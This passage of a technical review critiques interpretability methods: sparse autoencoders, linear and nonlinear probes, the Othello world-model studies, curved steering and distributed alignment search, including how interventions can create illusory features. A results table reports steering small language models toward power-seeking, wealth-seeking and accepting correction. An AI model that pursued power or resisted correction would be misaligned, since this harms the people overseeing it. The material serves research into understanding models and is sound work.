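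Poor agreement between seeds doesn't show that the network isn't sparse. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. The linear and sparse assumptions were both exactly true, and some directions were much more common than others, as in real text. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%. The test had more active features per dimension than the same researchers' SAEs for Gemma, which typically had 160 in 2,304 dimensions, but it shows that an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well with mostly wrong features.

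Good agreement between SAEs isn't strong evidence of sparse, linear storage either. Suppose two SAEs each place n evenly spaced features around the same circle, starting at arbitrary points. Every feature is at most 180/n degrees from the nearest feature in the other SAE. Researchers often count a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, as a match. So with four or more features in each SAE, every feature has a match, even though the positions are arbitrary in both.

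In Schupbach's terms, a new seed can rule out the explanation that a feature is an accident of the initial weights, but not that it is an effect of the encoder, the sparsity pressure or the training data, because these stay the same. Researchers can also design SAEs to agree more across seeds. Partly for this purpose, *Aligned Training* (2026) requires the dot product of each encoder row and its decoder column to be 1. Using a different type of SAE is a better check than changing the seed because the projection changes, though the decoder still represents features as straight directions.

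### The case for sparse features

A researcher who already has labels has little reason to prefer SAEs, since simple baselines detected and steered concepts better in AxBench. The main advantage of SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody has thought to label. Using their grouping method, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found a curve for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text, and they cite other work that used SAEs to find candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data. Hindupur and colleagues cite features of protein models that correlate with binding sites. A researcher could have tested any of these ideas with a probe, but only after thinking of it. An SAE feature can suggest a useful concept without being one of the network's own units, though, and Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAE features as a practical way to break activations down, not as a list of what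 the network uses.

Board games give some of the best evidence that SAEs can find learned structure. Heap and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language because of the input. A rare word often has a meaning of its own, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse in the record of moves.

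SAEs can also produce results that contradict what their users assume. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied models that place images and captions in one shared space. Researchers had assumed that a concept has the same direction for both. The team trained separate SAEs on the images and the captions, then matched features that were active on the same image-caption pairs. The two features for baseball had a cosine similarity of only 0.58. Some of that gap could be the kind of difference found between SAEs trained with different random seeds, but keeping the two SAEs separate also improved retrieval and steering.

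The fullest defence comes from Peng and colleagues, whose uniqueness theorem assumes that a sparse description exists. They call the true features atoms, and their theory explains why SAEs can disagree even if atoms are real. An SAE with m features has too few for all the atoms, so it should recover the common ones first. They prove that a sufficiently well-trained SAE recovers atom i whenever

p_i ≥ C·T(m),

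where p_i is how often the atom is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. The proof requires, among other things, that no two atoms always occur together.

This leads to three predictions, which they tested on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. The activations came from two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

- Larger SAEs should keep many features of smaller ones. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every one of the five larger sizes.
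- SAEs trained on different texts should share features. Between 26 and 59% matched across pairs of datasets. For principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.
- Large SAEs should contain both broad and narrow concepts. For places, species and word prefixes, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes.

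These predictions were risky because many researchers believed that broad features split into ever narrower ones as SAEs grow. Many more features persisted in the experiments than the theorem guarantees. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of m, yet about 3,000 of the 4,096 features persisted.

The comparison with principal components makes it unlikely that the agreement comes only from a few directions of large variation that all the datasets share. But principal components are an easy baseline to beat, since they can rotate a lot when two directions have similar variance. The threshold for a match was also only 0.7, which arbitrary positions on a curve could meet, and some of the shared features may reflect the sparsity of the text. Repeating the comparison on untrained versions of the embedding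 models would help measure the effect of the text's sparsity.

Peng and colleagues found that a feature for the prefix "a" became less accurate in medium-sized SAEs, as narrower features such as "ab" and "ap" took over part of its role, and recovered in the largest ones. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active features per text as the largest. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from overly strict sparsity settings. If so, the SAE imposed the split, and a researcher who trained only one medium-sized SAE could not have known.

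## What do nonlinear probes and curved steering reveal?

Linear probes, difference-in-means vectors and SAEs can return only directions, so researchers need other methods to test whether a network stores a concept in some other way. Nonlinear probes can read a concept from curves, distances or combinations of directions, and curved steering moves an activation along a curve. These methods have found encodings that linear methods describe badly. But a flexible method can also succeed when the network doesn't store the concept nonlinearly, and one of the best-known nonlinear results in interpretability turned out to depend on how the researchers labelled their data.

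### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of squares played, not the board or the rules, yet its predicted next move was legal 99.99% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a new model trained without the quarter of all possible games that begin with one particular opening move still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

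Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These were the lowest error rates in any layer:

| Probe | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear, with two layers | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Training the model barely improved the linear probe's accuracy but made the nonlinear probe almost perfect. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. To support this, they adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc flipped, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on that board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

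A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same model and labelled discs "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent. The best linear probe was now 99.6% accurate. With black and white labels, the best linear probe had reached 75.0% and the nonlinear probe 98.7%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own model and found almost the same difference in linear probe accuracy between the two sets of labels.

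A small example shows how the labels can matter this much. Suppose the network stores the owner of a disc along one axis, with m = 1 for "mine" and m = −1 for "yours", and the player to move along another, with s = 1 for black and s = −1 for white. A disc is black when m and s are equal, so black discs are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two colours. Both also average (0, 0), so their difference in means is zero. But a nonlinear probe needs only two ReLU units:

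ReLU(m + s) + ReLU(−m − s) − 1.

This equals 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. The example also explains why the linear probe was about 75% accurate. Roughly 53% of the squares were empty, and a linear probe can identify those. If it is at chance on the colour of the other 47%, its accuracy should be about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%.

If this account is correct, the network stored the owner of each disc, and the nonlinear probe worked out the colour from that. The intervention could not have revealed this, because on any given turn, changing a disc from black to white also switches it between "mine" and "yours", so both descriptions predict the same new legal moves.

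Nanda and colleagues steered the model by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the nonlinear method. To remove a disc from the board, they added the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method.

A failed linear probe can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels. But someone committed to linear encoding could keep trying new labels until a linear probe succeeded. The Othello labels deserve more trust because they also fit other evidence. Both teams found attention heads, the components that carry information from one position to another, that attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves. This suggests that the network processes the game in terms of "mine" and "yours" whether or not anyone trains a probe on it.

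Even with the right labels, the probe did not show where the model used the board. Hazineh and colleagues could read the board linearly from one-layer models, but changing the board the probe read did not change the predicted moves to match. In their eight-layer model, such changes worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where the probe was close to its most accurate. Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game, the model often computed the legal moves in a layer before the one where their probe could first read the whole board. They suspect that the model has simpler shortcuts for positions with few empty squares.

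Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, argued that probes can pick up accidental correlations, so they compared models with one another instead of using probes. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and learned a linear map from the final activations of one to those of another. After this mapping, the activations had cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.97. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probing results that the models represent the board.

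This similarity doesn't help decide whether the networks represent the board linearly, though, because a linear map can also align nonlinear representations. For example, if two networks both stored the time of day on a circle, a rotation, which is a linear map, could line up the circles perfectly. The similarity may also have a simpler cause. Final activations determine the predicted moves, so models that make similar predictions should have similar final activations, whatever their earlier layers do. The models compared had also trained on only 20,000 games, and on the random games they still chose illegal moves 27 to 38% of the time, so they can't all have shared an accurate board.

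### Could the probe have learned the task itself?

A nonlinear probe with enough hidden units can approximate almost any function of an activation. Activations also retain a lot of information about the input, so a powerful probe could compute a concept from traces of the words or moves, even if the network never computed it. In the extreme case, someone could train a large probe to compute an Othello board directly from the list of moves. Li and colleagues found that their probes became more accurate as they added hidden units, which is what we would expect if larger probes compute more of the board themselves.

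Their comparison with an untrained model shows that the trained network must have contributed something, because the same nonlinear probe had an error rate of at least 25% on the untrained model. But the comparison can't show how much of the computation the network did and how much the probe did. A probe that only has to multiply m by s will fail on an untrained network, which hasn't computed m, and succeed on a trained one.

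Researchers can test what a probe can memorise by giving it a control task, in which the labels have no meaning. For example, Tigges and colleagues used film-review prompts built from 85 adjectives. A researcher could turn these into a control task by tossing a coin for each adjective and labelling every prompt that contains it A or B. The network can't have a concept that corresponds to these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising individual words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a large nonlinear probe is 98% accurate for sentiment and 95% accurate for the coin tosses, while a small linear probe scores 94% and 60%. The linear probe has a selectivity of 34 points and the nonlinear one only 3. Despite its lower accuracy, the linear probe is better evidence that the network organises these words by sentiment.

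Linear probes can also fail this test. Activations in the smallest GPT-2 have 768 entries, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can produce any labelling of 85 points unless the points lie in a special arrangement. A linear probe could therefore learn the coin tosses perfectly. Testing on adjectives that were absent from the training prompts solves this problem, because a real sentiment direction should still work on them, while no probe can predict their coin tosses better than chance.

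Another approach measures how much a probe has to learn before it succeeds. Imagine that two people have the activations for 1,000 sentences, but only one of them has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Sending each yes-or-no label directly takes 1,000 bits. Alternatively, both can train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the next message. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is

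L = −Σ log₂ p(y_i | h_i, earlier examples).

This total is called a description length. Suppose a linear probe can only guess for the first 50 labels, then gives every correct label a probability of 0.99. Each guess takes one bit and each later label about 0.0145 bits, for a total of about 64 bits. A nonlinear probe that needs 500 examples to become equally good uses about 507 bits. Both have the same final accuracy, but the linear probe extracts the concept from the activations far more easily. For black and white discs in Othello, the nonlinear probe should have the shorter description length, because a linear probe never learns the colours however many examples it is trained on.

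Description length therefore depends on the labels too, and a low value doesn't show that the network uses the concept. But both measures are useful when a nonlinear probe beats a linear one by a few points, since the gap may come from the nonlinear probe's greater capacity.

Nonlinear probes do not always outperform linear ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared linear probes with two powerful nonlinear classifiers on the final activations of image models. For 39 attributes of faces, such as smiling or baldness, the linear probes and both nonlinear classifiers each had an average AUROC of 0.88. For visual artefacts in photographs of skin lesions, each scored 0.91. Difference in means, another linear method, scored lower on both tasks, with 0.83 and 0.86, so the choice among linear methods mattered more than the choice between linear and nonlinear ones.

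These results come only from the last layer of image models, so they may not carry over to the middle layers of language models. The researchers also trained on at most 500 examples of each class, which may be too few for a flexible classifier to show an advantage. In the Othello model, which is the nearest comparison in a language model, nonlinear probes also did no better than linear ones once the labels were right.

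Equal scores don't show that the network stores a concept along a straight line, either. In the earlier clock example, a linear probe separates midnight from 8 a.m. perfectly even though the times lie on a circle, so a nonlinear probe has nothing to improve. Yes-or-no labels are a poor way to look for a curve because they divide examples into only two groups. Finding a curve requires examples of many values in between.

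### Sequences stored by size

Relabelling can't fix every failed linear probe. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read a sequence of up to nine symbols, each from a set of 30, and then repeat it. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single activation at each step. By the end of the sequence, that activation has to contain every symbol and its position, so the researchers knew what information to look for.

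The smallest networks distinguished positions by size. Suppose each symbol has its own direction, e_a for a, e_b for b and so on. The network might store the sequence b, a, c as

h = e_b + 0.1e_a + 0.01e_c.

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the largest component, b, and then removes e_b. This leaves a with the largest component, so the network outputs a next. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. Symbols in different positions share the same directions, so no direction belongs to the second position alone. Similarly, multiplying 0.352 by a constant and adding another can't isolate the 5.

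The researchers reached this explanation by testing three hypotheses with interventions. They first looked for a separate flat subspace for each position. They learned a rotation of the activation, assigned the rotated dimensions to positions, and replaced the dimensions for some positions with values from another sequence. If the hypothesis is right, the network should then repeat a mixture of the two sequences. They next tried a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols. Finally, to change the symbol at position j under the onion hypothesis, they added

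s_j(e_new − e_old),

where the scale s_j depends on the position and can shrink exponentially along the sequence. The table gives the percentage of sequences that the networks repeated correctly, first without any intervention and then after each kind.

| Entries in the activation | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
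| Separate subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Separate subspace for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

In the two smallest networks, both linear hypotheses failed almost completely and the onion hypothesis mostly succeeded. The two largest networks had a separate subspace for each position. The paper's introduction also describes the networks with 128 entries as linear, but neither linear intervention worked well on them.

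Two controls make the result more convincing. To check whether the search for subspaces was too weak to succeed in small networks, Csordás and colleagues tried it on equally small networks that did not receive their own earlier outputs while repeating the sequence, and it succeeded. They also removed the exponential part of the onion intervention, and its accuracy fell to 21%.

The onion intervention also worked on the large networks, even though these had linear subspaces. The researchers think it was flexible enough to imitate how those networks store symbols, because the scale can differ for every entry of the activation. Its success alone would therefore not have shown that any network stores symbols by size. The argument depends on the linear interventions having failed in the smallest networks.

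On networks with 64 entries, neither a linear probe nor a standard nonlinear one could decode the whole sequence at once. A probe designed for the onion, which removes each symbol before decoding the next, was 98% accurate. The two standard probes failed because both were set up to decode every position at once. Someone who used only those two might have wrongly concluded from their agreement that the activation did not contain the sequence.

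Steering might have given the right answer here. The activation h is still a sum of vectors. If we take many random sequences with b in second place and many with a there, the other symbols cancel on average, and the difference in means is 0.1(e_b − e_a). Adding this vector should change an a in second place to a b, even though no linear probe can reliably read which symbol is there. In the terms of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, the network would have something close to linear representation without linear accessibility. If a steering vector works on a concept that no linear probe can find, that is a reason to suspect this kind of encoding.

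Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks store symbols by size to save space. A network needs almost 300 directions to give 30 symbols a separate direction at each position, but the onion needs only 30. Large language models also have many more concepts than dimensions, so they might face a similar pressure. But the onion only suits information that a network needs in a fixed order, and the researchers say it can't work as a general form of storage.

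### Curves in language models

Researchers have found curved encodings in large pretrained models too. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of days of the week on a circle, numbers on a helix in models that do modular arithmetic, and species along a curved surface in a model of DNA. Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that a language model tracks the length of a line of text as a position along a curve.

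In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity they could set exactly. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers then varied the mean from 300 to 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100, and recorded the activation at the comma before the next number.

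When the researchers projected the activations onto a few directions, the different means formed a smooth curve. This is good evidence that the encoding bends, because such a projection can't turn points on a straight line into a curve. Varying the standard deviation while keeping the mean at 500 gave a second curve. The researchers couldn't reconstruct the activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding the two curves. This would have worked if the model had stored the two quantities along separate straight directions.

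Linear probes still predicted the mean very well. A classifier with a separate set of weights for each of nine means was 87% accurate in the earliest layer and 99% in the last. The weights changed smoothly from one mean to the next, so the researchers could estimate the weights for a mean of 350 from the ones for 300 and 400. They describe the result as a field of linear probes, each suited to a different part of the curve.

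In another test, a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked on nearby pairs of means but became less accurate on more distant ones. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign of curvature, but a straight line could give the same result. A boundary halfway between 300 and 350 puts 650 and 700 on the same side, so the probe can't distinguish them unless the threshold moves with the pair. Steering is a better test of curvature.

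### Do curved paths steer better?

Sarfati and colleagues computed the difference in means between activations for 300 and 700 and added half of it to activations for 300. If the model stored the mean along a straight line, this should produce a mean of 500 and leave the standard deviation at 100. The model could in principle have worked this way. For a normal distribution, the log probability of a number x is

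log p(x) = (μ/σ²)x − x²/(2σ²) + a constant that does not depend on x.

With σ fixed, changing μ affects the relative probabilities only through the first term, and in proportion to μ. The model computes its log probabilities from the last layer by rescaling and then applying a linear step. If we ignore the rescaling, a straight line in the last layer could therefore represent every mean exactly.

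Along the straight path, the predictions had become much too spread out by the time the predicted mean reached 500. When the researchers instead moved the activations along a curve fitted to the averages for all nine means, the spread stayed close to 100. They show the difference in plots but don't give a single number for it.

This is a discriminating test in Schupbach's sense, because linear and curved encoding would produce different results, and it counts against a single straight direction for the mean. But it doesn't show that steering needs a curved path. The fitted curve passed through the average activation for 500, while the straight vector was computed only from the averages for 300 and 700. A straight vector from the average for 300 to the average for 500 would also have ended on the curve. Curved steering also had limits, since a method that builds its curved path from probe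 weights kept the spread correct only between 300 and 500.

Raval and colleagues tested curved steering on traits that are harder to define. Their method, Curveball steering, first gives each activation new coordinates that include products of its entries, so an activation (a, b) gets coordinates such as a², ab and b². The method keeps the main directions of variation in this larger space, finds the difference in means there, and adds it. It then searches for an ordinary activation that matches the result, and adds back the part of the original that the new coordinates failed to capture. A straight step in the new coordinates usually corresponds to a curved one in the original space. In an earlier example, the difference in means missed confidence stored as distance from the origin. Curveball steering could in principle detect it, because the average of a² + b² would be 1 for unconfident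 activations and 4 for confident ones.

They compared the method with an ordinary difference in means on two small language models. The first four rows of the table give the largest rise, in percentage points, in the probability that the model chose an answer showing the trait. The last four give the change in a language-model judge's score, out of 100, for open-ended answers.

| Trait | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved |
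|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

Raval and colleagues say that the curved method consistently outperforms the straight one. This fairly describes the multiple-choice results, where the curved method won seven of eight comparisons, but not the open-ended results, where it won three, lost four and tied one. Some of those losses were large.

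The curved method's wins may come from its greater flexibility rather than from curvature. A difference in means adds the same vector to every activation, while Curveball steering varies both the direction and the size of the step. Raval and colleagues divided the activations for one trait into clusters and computed a straight steering vector for each, and these vectors pointed in quite different directions from the overall one. If using one straight vector per cluster steered as well as the curved method, the gain would come from adapting to the context and would not require a curve. The straight method also had almost no effect on Phi's multiple-choice answers, possibly because its vectors needed a different layer or strength. If so, the largest wins are weak evidence for either explanation.

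Raval and colleagues ran a useful check on flexibility, using artificial activations on spheres whose curvature they could control. The straight and curved methods performed similarly when the surface was nearly flat, but when it was strongly curved, the straight method pushed points far off the surface and the curved one was clearly better. The curved method's flexibility therefore gives it no automatic advantage on flat data. But each artificial class was a single patch of a sphere, so the test doesn't cover flat data in which different clusters need different directions.

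They also tried to measure the curvature of real activations. They trained autoencoders to compress the activations, then compared the length of the shortest path between two points along the learned surface with the straight-line distance between the points' compressed versions. They argue that a ratio above 1 means the space is curved. But their ratio also depends on scale. If decompression tripled every distance, the ratio would be 3 even for flat data. Their measure is also designed to lengthen paths through regions where the autoencoders disagree.

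Even a correct measure of curvature would not show how the network stores a particular concept, because activations can form a curved surface while a linear probe still reads that concept perfectly. For example, the points (t, t²) lie on a parabola, but a linear probe with weights (1, 0) recovers t exactly. Unreliable steering does not establish that a concept is curved either. Braun attributes it to concepts that are often nonlinear, but the same failures could arise if a behaviour had several straight directions, each suited to different prompts.

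Another method's results suggest that flexibility can help without a curved path. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) trained small additions to a model's attention matrices, so that the effect on the activations varies with the text. They trained on pairs of better and worse answers for many concepts, then tested the method on concepts not used in training. On the AxBench steering test, it scored higher than prompting, the strongest method in that benchmark, on all six models tested. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, it scored 1.51 out of 2, compared with 1.05 for prompting. On a test of personality traits, the two methods each scored higher on three models, with tiny differences.

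MetaSteer differs from a fixed steering vector in its training data, its location and how much it can adapt to the text, so its gains can't be credited to nonlinearity alone. Jafari and colleagues compared its average effect on the activations with an ordinary difference in means and found the two closely aligned for only some concepts. They point out that even a poor match doesn't rule out a different fixed direction that would work just as well. A fair test of curved encoding would give the straight method the same training data and a similar number of adjustable parameters, for example by letting it choose among several vectors.

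### Three kinds of failure

A network may store a concept linearly even when no single direction describes it. For example, the days of the week could lie on a circle in a plane, with one linear probe reading the horizontal coordinate and another reading the vertical one. Csordás and colleagues treat this as a challenge to the idea that every feature is one-dimensional, and they cite Chris Olah's argument that one-dimensionality is not the important part of the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers can still use linear methods for such a concept if they look for planes or larger flat subspaces, but they have to account for the circle when steering, as in the clock example.

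A concept can also lie on a curve that is nearly straight over short distances, as the mean does in Sarfati's experiment. Linear probes then work if each one covers a limited range, and a steering vector works if the step is short or leads directly to the intended value. If a probe, a difference in means and an SAE feature all give the same direction for means of 300 and 350, that direction may well be right for that stretch of the curve. The agreement is misleading only if someone uses the same direction for a mean of 700.

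The most serious failure occurs when no fixed subspace contains the concept separately from everything else, as in the onion networks. Neither adding linear directions nor looking at a smaller range of values helps a probe there, because how the activation encodes the second symbol depends on the first. The colours of the Othello discs seemed to be such a case until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels. No such relabelling is apparent for the onion networks. The task requires the network to output each symbol in its place, and linear interventions failed for both single symbols and neighbouring pairs.

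None of these experiments shows a pretrained language model using an encoding of this last kind to produce its output. The curves found in such models can still be read by linear probes, at least in pieces. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could also learn onion-like encodings, but they tested only recurrent networks. Their result refutes the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis for neural networks in general, but leaves open how often language models depart from it. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such encodings are rare in language models, because most intervention methods search only for linear subspaces, and even a standard nonlinear probe failed to detect the onion encoding.

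## Are causal interventions an independent test?

A probe only reads activations, so even a perfect one can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Many researchers regard interventions as stronger evidence because they change an activation and measure the effect on the output. But the usual search for places to intervene considers only linear subspaces, so it relies on the same assumption as probes, steering vectors and SAEs, that features are straight directions. Dropping that assumption causes a different problem, because a flexible enough search can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

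### Copying part of an activation

Steering tests whether the output moves in roughly the expected direction. An interchange intervention tests a more exact prediction, derived from a proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". One possible algorithm works out whether the giver was named first and stores the answer as a yes-or-no variable. It then outputs the second name if the answer is yes and the first name if it is no.

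To test this, a researcher needs another sentence, for example one in which Tom and Anna find a key and Tom gives it to Anna. The variable is "yes" in the key sentence and "no" in the mango sentence. The researcher runs the network on both, copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds the variable from the key sentence (the source) into the mango sentence (the base), and lets the network finish. According to the algorithm, the output should now be "Kristi". If the network outputs "Anna", the copied part probably held a name, and if it still outputs "Juana", the copied part made no difference. An output of "Kristi" is informative because it is the wrong answer to the mango sentence and doesn't appear in the key sentence.

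Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after copying matches the algorithm's. With two possible answers, guessing gives about 50%. In the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if the two respond the same way to such interventions.

### Searching for the right part

Networks rarely store a variable in a few dedicated neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, φ. This invertible function turns an activation into a new list of numbers, some of which should hold the variable. The intervention applies φ to the source and base activations, copies those numbers from the source to the base, and applies the inverse of φ to the result. Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust φ so that the outputs after copying match the algorithm's as often as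 possible. The researcher decides in advance how many numbers to copy.

In its standard form, φ is a rotation. If the researcher copies one number, and q is the direction of length one that it measures, the new activation is

h′ = h_base + [q·(h_source − h_base)]q.

This amounts to steering along q, with a strength that depends on the two inputs. Copying k numbers does the same along k perpendicular directions, so standard DAS can find only flat subspaces. A rotation also reads and writes along the same direction. A more general linear map can read along w and write along v:

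h′ = h_base + [w·(h_source − h_base)]v, where w·v = 1.

The earlier example of "happy" and "cat" needed this extra freedom.

### Can an intervention create the effect it finds?

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that copying activations in a subspace from one input to another can change the output even if the network doesn't normally use that subspace for the concept. This illusion requires a direction that tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output, and a dormant direction that hardly varies on ordinary inputs but would change the output if it did.

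Suppose one component of a model has an activation with two numbers. The first is −1 for sentences about a man and 1 for sentences about a woman, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary sentence, though the model would switch from "he" to "she" if it rose to 1. The model normally chooses its pronouns through a different component. Copying either number on its own from a sentence about a woman, (1, 0), to one about a man, (−1, 0), has no effect. But if DAS finds the diagonal q = (0.71, 0.71), copying along it gives

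(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1),

and the model writes "she". The difference in the first number has activated the second. Makelov and colleagues expect high-dimensional activations to contain suitable dormant directions for many concepts, and point out that the illusion extends to larger subspaces, since a researcher can add directions that barely vary with the concept.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. (Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both papers.) According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu et al. argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating interventions, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. They also argued that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses directions the network normally ignores.

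The reply is right if the aim is control, because the diagonal in the example does control the pronoun. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model normally chooses pronouns through this component. Researchers usually cite agreement between methods to support claims about how a model normally works, so the objection matters here. Copying the two numbers separately would expose this illusion, but in a real network nobody knows in advance how to separate them.

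The more recent *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that doesn't need a dormant direction. It starts with an ordinary English model and a false rule that singular male subjects take "is" and singular female subjects take "are". The example adds a hypothetical neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. An alignment map can still link this neuron to the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

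For example, let the first number be the gender neuron, with −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let the second be −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A linear map can read along w = (1, 0) and write along v = (1, 2). Copying from "the woman" to "the man" then gives

(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 2) = (1, 3),

and the verb becomes plural. A rotation has less freedom. The most it can do here is to move the second number from −1 to 0, which leaves the model undecided, though it would succeed if the two genders were further apart.

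Ordinary behaviour would be enough to reject this rule, because the unmodified model writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter". The danger is greater when the false account predicts the same ordinary outputs as the true one, as in the pronoun example. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also trained linear alignment maps on real models and found such parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a feature must pass the intervention test to be a faithful account of the model, but that passing isn't enough.

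Suppose a probe finds a direction that tracks a concept, and steering finds a different direction that changes the output. DAS can join the two into a single feature that passes its own test. The three results would then look like independent confirmation, even though the DAS result could have come from combining the other two.

### Any network, any algorithm

A linear map can at least fail, because once training has fixed what it does to a limited number of independent activations, it has no freedom left. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit there is always a map that fits perfectly. Their theorem covers any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

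- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network is wide and deep enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers to the task.

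These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights satisfy the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They concede that the third can fail, since some language models can't produce every word in their vocabulary.

The proof works because copying creates combinations that no real input produces. After the copy, the new list of numbers describes the mango sentence, in which the giver was named second, but includes a variable indicating that the giver was named first. Because this never occurs naturally, the map can convert the list back into any activation that makes the network output "Kristi". The remaining numbers still identify the sentence, so the map can act as a lookup table with a separate entry for every sentence and copied value. This only requires that some activation makes the network produce each answer.

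The theorem establishes that such a map exists, but not that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the hierarchical equality task, the input is four short lists of numbers, and the network has to decide whether the first two lists match and the last two match, or neither pair does. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate. One proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results, and another stores only whether the first pair matches.

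With linear maps, the accuracy of both algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer. From this result alone, a researcher could have concluded that the network computes the comparisons early and later discards them. With a nonlinear map, built from a small invertible neural network, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. But the most flexible maps also scored above 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

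A third algorithm, which stores the first list of numbers, scored about 50% with every map. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists here too, but training the nonlinear map didn't find it. The nonlinear map fitted 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but never exceeded 55% on the full set of 1.28 million, so it probably had too little capacity. A particular nonlinear map therefore can't fit every algorithm, but a researcher doesn't know beforehand which false ones it can fit.

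For the name task, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only those with at least 160 million learned to choose the right name, yet nonlinear maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. They also fitted it, less accurately, to the fully trained 31M and 70M models. The 410M model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the beginning. Accuracy with linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability and approached 100% only at the end of training.

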